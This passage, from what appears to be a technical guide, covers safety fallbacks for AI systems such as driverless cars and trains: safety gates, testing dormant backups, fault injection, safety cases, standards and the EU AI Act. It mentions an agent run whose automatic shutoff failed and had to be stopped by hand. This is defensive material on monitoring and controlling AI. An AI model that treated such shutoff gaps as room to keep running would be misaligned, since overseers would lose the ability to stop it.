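The objection is that probabilities matter even when they are uncertain. In the table, the rule ranks the fallback below no fallback, because the worst year with it includes the same accident plus the fallback's $3 million cost. The ranking does not reflect that the fallback makes the accident 10 times rarer. Taken literally, the rule also tends to favor shutting down, unless shutting down could itself have a terrible outcome. For example, if passengers drive when the trains stop, one of them may die in a car crash. Every option could then lead to a death, and the company has to consider how likely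 a death is under each.

The rule is more useful for deciding how to limit damage than for deciding whether to operate. A lower speed limit for a car or a spending cap for an agent reduces the worst loss even if the designers have misjudged how often the model fails. Designers who don't trust their probability estimates therefore have a good reason to prefer a cap to a more accurate monitor.

#### Safety as a fixed constraint

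A fixed limit on risk, such as aviation's limits on the probability of each kind of failure, prevents a company from trading passengers' lives for savings. Safety engineers first decide which designs are acceptable, and others compare prices only after that, so a large saving can't make anyone more willing to accept a weak design.

But somebody has to set the limit, and choosing between 0.2% and 0.1% is itself a judgment about how much safety is worth. Once a design meets the limit, the rule gives no reason to improve it, even if spending $10,000 would halve the remaining risk. And for rare catastrophes, a company may be unable to show that any design meets the limit, so it could end up guessing whether its own does.

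Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats some risks as intolerable, whatever a cost-benefit analysis shows. Below that limit, companies must keep reducing risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This requirement addresses the objection that a fixed limit gives no reason to improve, but it still relies on estimates of probability. For catastrophic losses, it is sensible to repeat the calculation with the most pessimistic probability that informed analysts defend. If the safeguard is justified even under the optimistic estimate, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the result depends on the estimate, the company should say openly which one it chose and why.

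### A study that puts safety first and cost second

In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) examine which backup parts of a driverless car a designer could remove, move or merge without making the car unsafe. They consider cost only after a design has passed what they call a safety gate, so no saving can make up for failing it.

The study considers an invented car with 18 main parts, including eight sensors, in six urban conditions such as night, rain and fog. The gate checks what the car can still do after each fault on a list. The car as a whole must retain enough of each capability it needs, such as detecting objects or steering. Its sensors must also still cover each direction well enough, because a car with excellent sensors at the back may be unable to judge the speed of something in front.

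How much protection a self-driving car needs depends on what it must do after a fault. It must retain 70% of its normal perception to keep driving, but 50% is enough to stop safely.

In a simplified example of the scoring, a car has one camera, one lidar and one radar, all facing forward in fog. Using the study's invented scores, the three sensors together rate 0.90 out of 1 for detecting objects. If the radar fails, this falls to 0.70, or 77% of the original, so the car may keep driving. Judging the speed of other vehicles depends heavily on radar, so that score falls from 0.95 to 0.45, or 48% of the original, which is too low even for a safe stop.

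The full car failed the gate at first. It had to keep driving after every kind of sensor fault, and in six cases its sensors didn't cover some direction well enough. The worst gap was in judging the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. The same car passed, with no change to its hardware, once the researchers let it stop after camera, lidar and radar failures instead of driving on.

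Removing parts saved very little. The rear camera was the only part the designers could remove by itself, and they could not remove any two parts together. Merging parts saved more. The cheapest design removes the rear lidar and gives part of its job to the front lidar, which cuts the car's lifetime cost by 5.55%.

Ferreira and Fallahi tested this saving against 5,000 combinations of values for 12 uncertain cost assumptions, such as the price of a lidar and the effort needed to validate the merged sensor. The design remained cheaper than the original in all 5,000, by at least 0.75% and by a median of 4.78%.

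This does not mean that a real carmaker could save money this way, let alone with near certainty. Ferreira and Fallahi chose the sensor scores, safety limits, part costs and ranges of uncertainty themselves, to show how the method works. Sampling the ranges 5,000 times shows that the saving holds under the cost assumptions they tried, but more samples wouldn't make those assumptions more realistic. The samples also varied only the costs, so they didn't test whether the design would still pass the gate with different sensor scores, or whether a front lidar could do half of a rear lidar's job, as the design assumes. The researchers say that their results are not evidence that anyone can remove a part from a commercial vehicle.

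The calculation also omits the cost of interrupted trips, towing and idle vehicles, which could reverse the result. The cheapest design assumes that stopping is an adequate response to four of the five kinds of sensor trouble. If a car costs $100,000 over its life and each extra stop costs $300, both illustrative figures, 19 extra stops would cancel the 5.55% saving. Any harm from a stopped car blocking an ambulance would be additional.

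The researchers count such changes separately, and the saving depends closely on them. When they allowed only three kinds of sensor trouble, rather than four, to end in a stop, the best saving that held up in 95% of the samples fell from 2.25% to 1.11%. Part of the apparent saving on hardware therefore comes from letting the car stop more often.

Thus, even if a safety gate excludes cost from the decision, cost can still influence the definition of what the car must do after a fault. Smith's objection to minimal risk conditions applies here too, since a developer can meet almost any requirement if it also decides how little the fallback has to achieve. A regulator who used such a gate would need to specify the required behavior, including where the car may stop and how often, before anyone searched for savings.

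## Testing the fallback and showing that it works

A fallback that is worth having in principle may still be broken when the system needs it. A driverless car uses its main software all day, so somebody notices within minutes if it stops working, but nobody notices that the backup power supply has failed until the main one fails too.

Engineers call this a dormant failure. Parts wear out or corrode, and software can stop working when the things around it change. For example, an engineer may retrain the main model and change its output format, so the monitor can no longer read it. The password that lets a remote operator take over may expire, or the emergency number on the dashboard may belong to someone who has left the company.

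### How often to test

Suppose a fallback fails silently at a rate *λ*, and engineers test it at intervals of *T*. If *λT* is small, the chance that it fails during one interval is about *λT*. The failure could come at any moment in the interval, so on average the fallback stays broken for half of it before a test reveals the problem. The average unavailability *U*, the share of time in which the fallback wouldn't work, is therefore

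*U* ≈ *λT* × ½ = *λT*/2

The table uses an illustrative rate of 0.1 failures a year.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% |
| 1 month | 0.4% |
| 1 week | 0.1% |

The fallback in the cost example was meant to cut the yearly probability of an accident from 1% to 0.1%. With yearly tests, the fallback is unavailable 5% of the time, so the probability is actually 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%, which is 45% higher than intended. With monthly tests, it is about 0.104%.

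The formula assumes that a test finds every failure. Suppose a monthly test finds only 90% of them, and the other 10% remain until an overhaul that happens every 10 years. The missed failures alone make the fallback unavailable 0.01 × 10/2 = 5% of the time, so it is unavailable slightly more often with the monthly test than with a thorough yearly one. A self-test that checks whether the backup battery has a voltage, but not whether it can drive the brakes, could easily miss this many failures.

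Testing too often can also make the fallback less available. If each test takes it out of service for an hour while the system keeps running, daily tests leave the system without a fallback 4.2% of the time. In this example, the best interval is about 17 days, which makes the fallback unavailable about 0.5% of the time.

Software needs a different testing schedule because updates break it more often than age does. An update can also break every copy at once. If worn parts make the fallback unavailable 5% of the time, about 50 cars in a fleet of 1,000 lack one at any moment, but a faulty update can leave all 1,000 without one until somebody runs a test. Engineers should therefore test the fallback after every change to the main model, the monitor or the network, even if no scheduled test is due.

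### Injecting faults

Testers use fault injection instead of waiting for a lidar to fail by itself. They make it fail, or feed the car the data it would receive if the lidar had failed. Before each test they need a pass criterion and a way to tell whether the system has met it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, uses the term "test oracle" for the source of information used to decide this. A fallback often has a simpler oracle than an AI component. A speedometer can show whether a car has slowed to 46 km/h, but somebody has to look at a picture to judge whether it shows a passenger.

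| Where | Faults to inject | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The lidar sends nothing, repeats its last scan, or loses half its points | The car starts braking within 1 second and reaches 46 km/h within 4 |
| Model | The door model reports "clear" for every picture | The doors reopen when they meet an arm, and the train stays put |
| Network | The remote connection drops, or every reply arrives 30 seconds late | The car parks out of traffic without a reply |

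In the test in the middle row, testers overwrite the model's output and see what the rest of the system does, which spares them the difficult search for a wheelchair that the model overlooks. But this makes any safeguard that uses the same camera look more reliable than it is, because the picture stays sharp during the test. In real use, glare that causes the model to make a mistake may also cause its monitor to make one. Testers therefore also need some runs with bad pictures.

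A fallback test should check the outcome as well as whether the system switched to the fallback. In Tsai and Hariri's highway simulations with faulty mission commands, the fallback had activated in all 30 missions that still failed. Testers who checked only for activation would have counted those 30 missions as successes.

Testing a monitor for unfamiliar objects is harder, since developers usually train on any example they can find. The National Academies suggest holding some examples back. For instance, developers could leave horse riders out of the training data and then measure how often the monitor flags them. The result is a fair estimate only if the held-back objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the car will meet after deployment, and the committee points out that nobody can check this beforehand.

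Most of these tests can run in simulation. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of workshop slides on a draft of TR 5469, recommends simulation for working through a chosen set of stressful scenarios. Physical tests cover far fewer cases, but they show whether the simulation is right and can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. According to the slides, simulation reproduces hardware delays poorly. For the car without lidar, an extra delay of 0.3 seconds at 78 km/h adds 6.5 m to its stopping distance.

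If 300 varied fault injections produce no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate for faults of that kind below 1%. Repeating one simulated fault 300 times may prove no more than running it once, because a deterministic simulation gives the same result every time.

### Forcing every change of mode

An agent with a normal mode and five degraded ones has 6 × 5 = 30 possible changes from one mode to another. Designers can forbid many of them, such as going straight from a full stop to unrestricted access. Testers should force each permitted change and attempt the forbidden ones to confirm that the software blocks them. They should also inject another fault halfway through a change, for example by blinding a camera while a car is slowing down after losing its lidar.

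Each change needs to work from end to end. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert worked but the automatic shutoff didn't, so a test of the alert alone could have passed that day. A better criterion is that within, say, 10 seconds of a simulated breach, the agent can no longer run any tool.

The return to normal deserves as much attention, because returning too early brings back the danger. Engineers can test it by repeatedly letting the lidar work for five seconds and then cutting it off. The car passes if it stays at or below 46 km/h throughout, since its specification requires the lidar to agree with the cameras for 60 seconds and an operator to confirm before the car returns to normal.

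Returning an agent's database to normal means restoring it from backup. In a restore drill, engineers load the backup into an isolated copy and count the records. The drill passes only if no records are missing and the current version of the program can read them.

### Overload drills and rehearsals

An operator also has to test how its staff handle requests from the whole fleet. In a drill for the example fleet, simulated cars could send requests to the 50 real assistants at nearly twice the rate the assistants can handle. The operator might pass if no urgent request waits more than two minutes and the software automatically stops accepting new trips.

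The December blackout in effect tested Waymo's emergency hotline without warning, and dispatchers spent most of their calls on hold. The hotline had already failed them in June. Under a criterion of one useful answer within two minutes, the June episode would have counted as a failed test, leaving time to fix the problem before December.

Rehearsals test whether people can do their part under realistic conditions, so they should use the real phone number, the night shift and staff who don't know the date in advance. One rehearsal could require a fire crew to move a stopped robotaxi within five minutes, using only the instructions it would have at the scene. The number of first responders who finish Waymo's online course doesn't show how many could move a car at night during a fire.

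The hotline's delays and the two and a half hours OpenAI's staff took to stop the September run by hand both happened in real emergencies. They show what went wrong under one set of conditions, but an operator has to repeat the same exercise after making repairs to know whether they worked.

### A safety case for one degraded mode

Developers use a safety case, rather than test results alone, to explain why a system is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something that people can examine, such as test results, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

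"After its lidar fails, the car won't hit a stationary obstacle on a dry road" is a better claim than "the degraded mode is safe," which is too vague to be true or false. The argument is that a car can't hit a stationary obstacle if it can always stop within the distance it has checked. This depends on several smaller claims. The evidence in the table is invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How a reviewer could attack it |
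|---|---|---|
| The car starts braking within 1 second | 300 injected failures, all within the limit | Every test cut the data off. A lidar that repeats its last scan may still look healthy |
| It can brake at 3 m/s² | Track tests on dry asphalt | The test car had new tires |
| Its other sensors detect obstacles 40 m ahead | 99.9% detection in 5,000 scenes | Few scenes were at night, and the average may hide one kind of obstacle |
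| It parks within 10 minutes or at the next highway exit | Simulated trips | The simulator always had a free parking space |

More tests could answer all four attacks, but no test can answer an attack on the argument itself. A reviewer might point out that a child can run into the road after the last scan, or that a truck can hit a slow car from behind. The developers would then have to add claims about moving people and traffic, or admit that the case covers only stationary obstacles.

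Another useful question, from Bloomfield and Rushby, is how much a case relies on AI components being trustworthy. Here, only the claim about detecting obstacles at 40 m clearly depends on a learned model. A reviewer with limited time should examine that claim most closely, because clean results from a learned model provide the least evidence about rare errors.

Some developers argue by comparison instead, claiming, for example, that the car is no more dangerous in fog than a human driver. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers often use such comparisons because they have no agreed right answers to test against. The comparison is weaker than it sounds if nobody certified the baseline. It can still be informative, but the developers have to show that the baseline is acceptable and that both drivers faced the same conditions.

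A safety case can also go out of date when the company has changed nothing. Lee and colleagues note that many companies build on language models that other firms own and may update without notice. After an update, the company's test results apply to a model it no longer uses. A reviewer should ask which version the developers tested and how they would know if it had changed. The paper proposes linking claims to live measurements, so that if the lidar failed in real use and the car took 1.4 seconds to brake, the first claim in the table would immediately be in doubt.

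The study calls for government bodies or accredited outsiders to check these cases, and for a registry to store the approved versions. It illustrates its templates with a government system for evaluating tenders, so it doesn't show how well they work for a physical fallback. The National Academies cite a more established example, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim.

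### What the standards ask for

International standards give designers patterns for a fallback but few firm requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, states that AI is "currently not treated in mature functional safety International Standards" and that some standards forbid its use. The report describes methods but doesn't require designers to use them.

Its draft, as Egawa and Mariani present it, contains three architectural patterns:

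- **Backup.** A "safe (suboptimal) back-up function", built without AI, takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. It can be as simple as doing nothing, if doing nothing is safe.
- **Supervision.** A supervisor restricts the AI component to "a safe subset of the action space".
- **Redundancy.** Several learned models do the same job, and a voter or similar mechanism combines their outputs.

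The slides recommend redundancy when designers have neither a backup nor known safe limits. It makes sense to prefer those two options, since engineers can verify a simple backup or a fixed limit much more easily than they can show that several models fail independently. To make the models fail differently, the slides suggest separate teams, labeling rules, training data, sensors and hardware.

ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into requirements in a new specification, TS 22440, because existing general standards "do not comprehensively address requirements for AI safety-critical systems", according to the British standards body BSI. Part 1 is to cover, among other things, the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI, according to *Artificial intelligence* by the German standards body DIN. The work is unfinished, and the comment period on the committee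 draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on April 11, 2026.

Carmakers have their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or PAS 8800. Its introduction says that, given the range of uses and the speed of change, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It instead helps each project build its own "assurance argument", another name for the reasoning in a safety case, and calls for re-evaluating that argument periodically while the cars are in use. This flexibility makes the reviewer's judgment more important, because a carmaker can follow the process and still present a weak argument. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for a two-part version, with one part on concepts and the other on general requirements.

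### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act goes further because it is law, but its wording on fallbacks is brief. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", but redundancy is optional, so they can try to meet the requirement in another way.

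Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The developer has to design that safe state in advance, because just cutting the power wouldn't safely stop a robot holding a heavy load or an agent that has charged a card but not booked the room.

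These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website. The stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance weren't ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as in employment and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
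| AI in products under EU product-safety laws | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the later date covers products in one section of the act's list. Cars, trains and aircraft are in a different section, so Articles 14 and 15 apply to them mainly through the separate laws for each industry. The text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) allows member states to let companies test such products in real conditions to find out whether they meet these requirements. The company must first agree on a test plan with the authorities.

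The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves performance, convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. To apply that exception honestly, a developer must first work out how the component could fail and what would happen next. Another change lets some systems satisfy the act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's separate law on the security of digital products. A car that is hard to hack can still have a dead backup battery, so complying with that law wouldn't show that a fallback works.

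### Reopening the list after near misses

Accidents are too rare to show whether a list of worst cases is right, but near misses are much more common. Suppose a train's door model misses one passenger in 10,000, and the pressure sensor independently fails to catch one in 1,000 of those misses. Over five million boardings, the operator can expect about 500 misses, but the chance of at least one trapped passenger is only about 39%. If 200 of the 500 misses involve wheelchair users, the operator can find the pattern before anybody is hurt.

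To collect this information, the operator has to record every time a safeguard activates, even if the passenger never notices. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a dependable system as moving between four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A door that reopens in time has gone from error back to OK. A train that stops and leaves service has failed safely. Accident statistics include only the unsafe failures, so they omit most of the evidence about how the system goes wrong.

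The record still omits anything the safeguard doesn't detect. For example, a strip of coat that is invisible to the camera and too thin for the pressure sensor leaves no entry. The operator therefore also needs passengers' complaints, staff reports and a random sample of door videos that somebody watches in full.

Analysts should decide in advance which events reopen the list:

- An event that isn't on the list, such as a coat strap in the door.
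- A known event that happens more often than they assumed. At an assumed rate of one miss in 10,000, they would expect 10 misses in 100,000 boardings. If misses were independent, 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.
- A broken assumption, even if nothing went wrong. The emergency hotline's failure in June 2025 belonged here.
- A problem that returns after a repair, as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones did.

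Once the list is open, the analysts add or correct the entry, check which other vehicles share the problem, inject the same fault in a test, and revise the claims the event weakened. They should also ask whether they drew the system's boundary too narrowly, as when an analysis of one robotaxi leaves out a hotline that hundreds of cars need at once.

If the event involved something new, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle, the National Academies want developers to collect examples, retrain the model and adjust how the car responds. But ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because the model gradually moves away from the behavior that engineers tested. A developer can restrict the system first, for example by keeping the cars off certain roads, and release the retrained model only after repeating the tests of the fallback and its transitions.

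The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after sale. Under the amended text, the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. That could leave companies with stand-alone systems only three months before their obligations begin, so they would be wise to start recording near misses before the template is published.

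Some failures would be too serious to learn from afterward. For systems whose failure could be irreversible, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using near-miss detection as an early warning, so that people can impose controls before development or deployment reaches a critical stage. This works only if somebody has the authority to stop development or deployment after a near miss.
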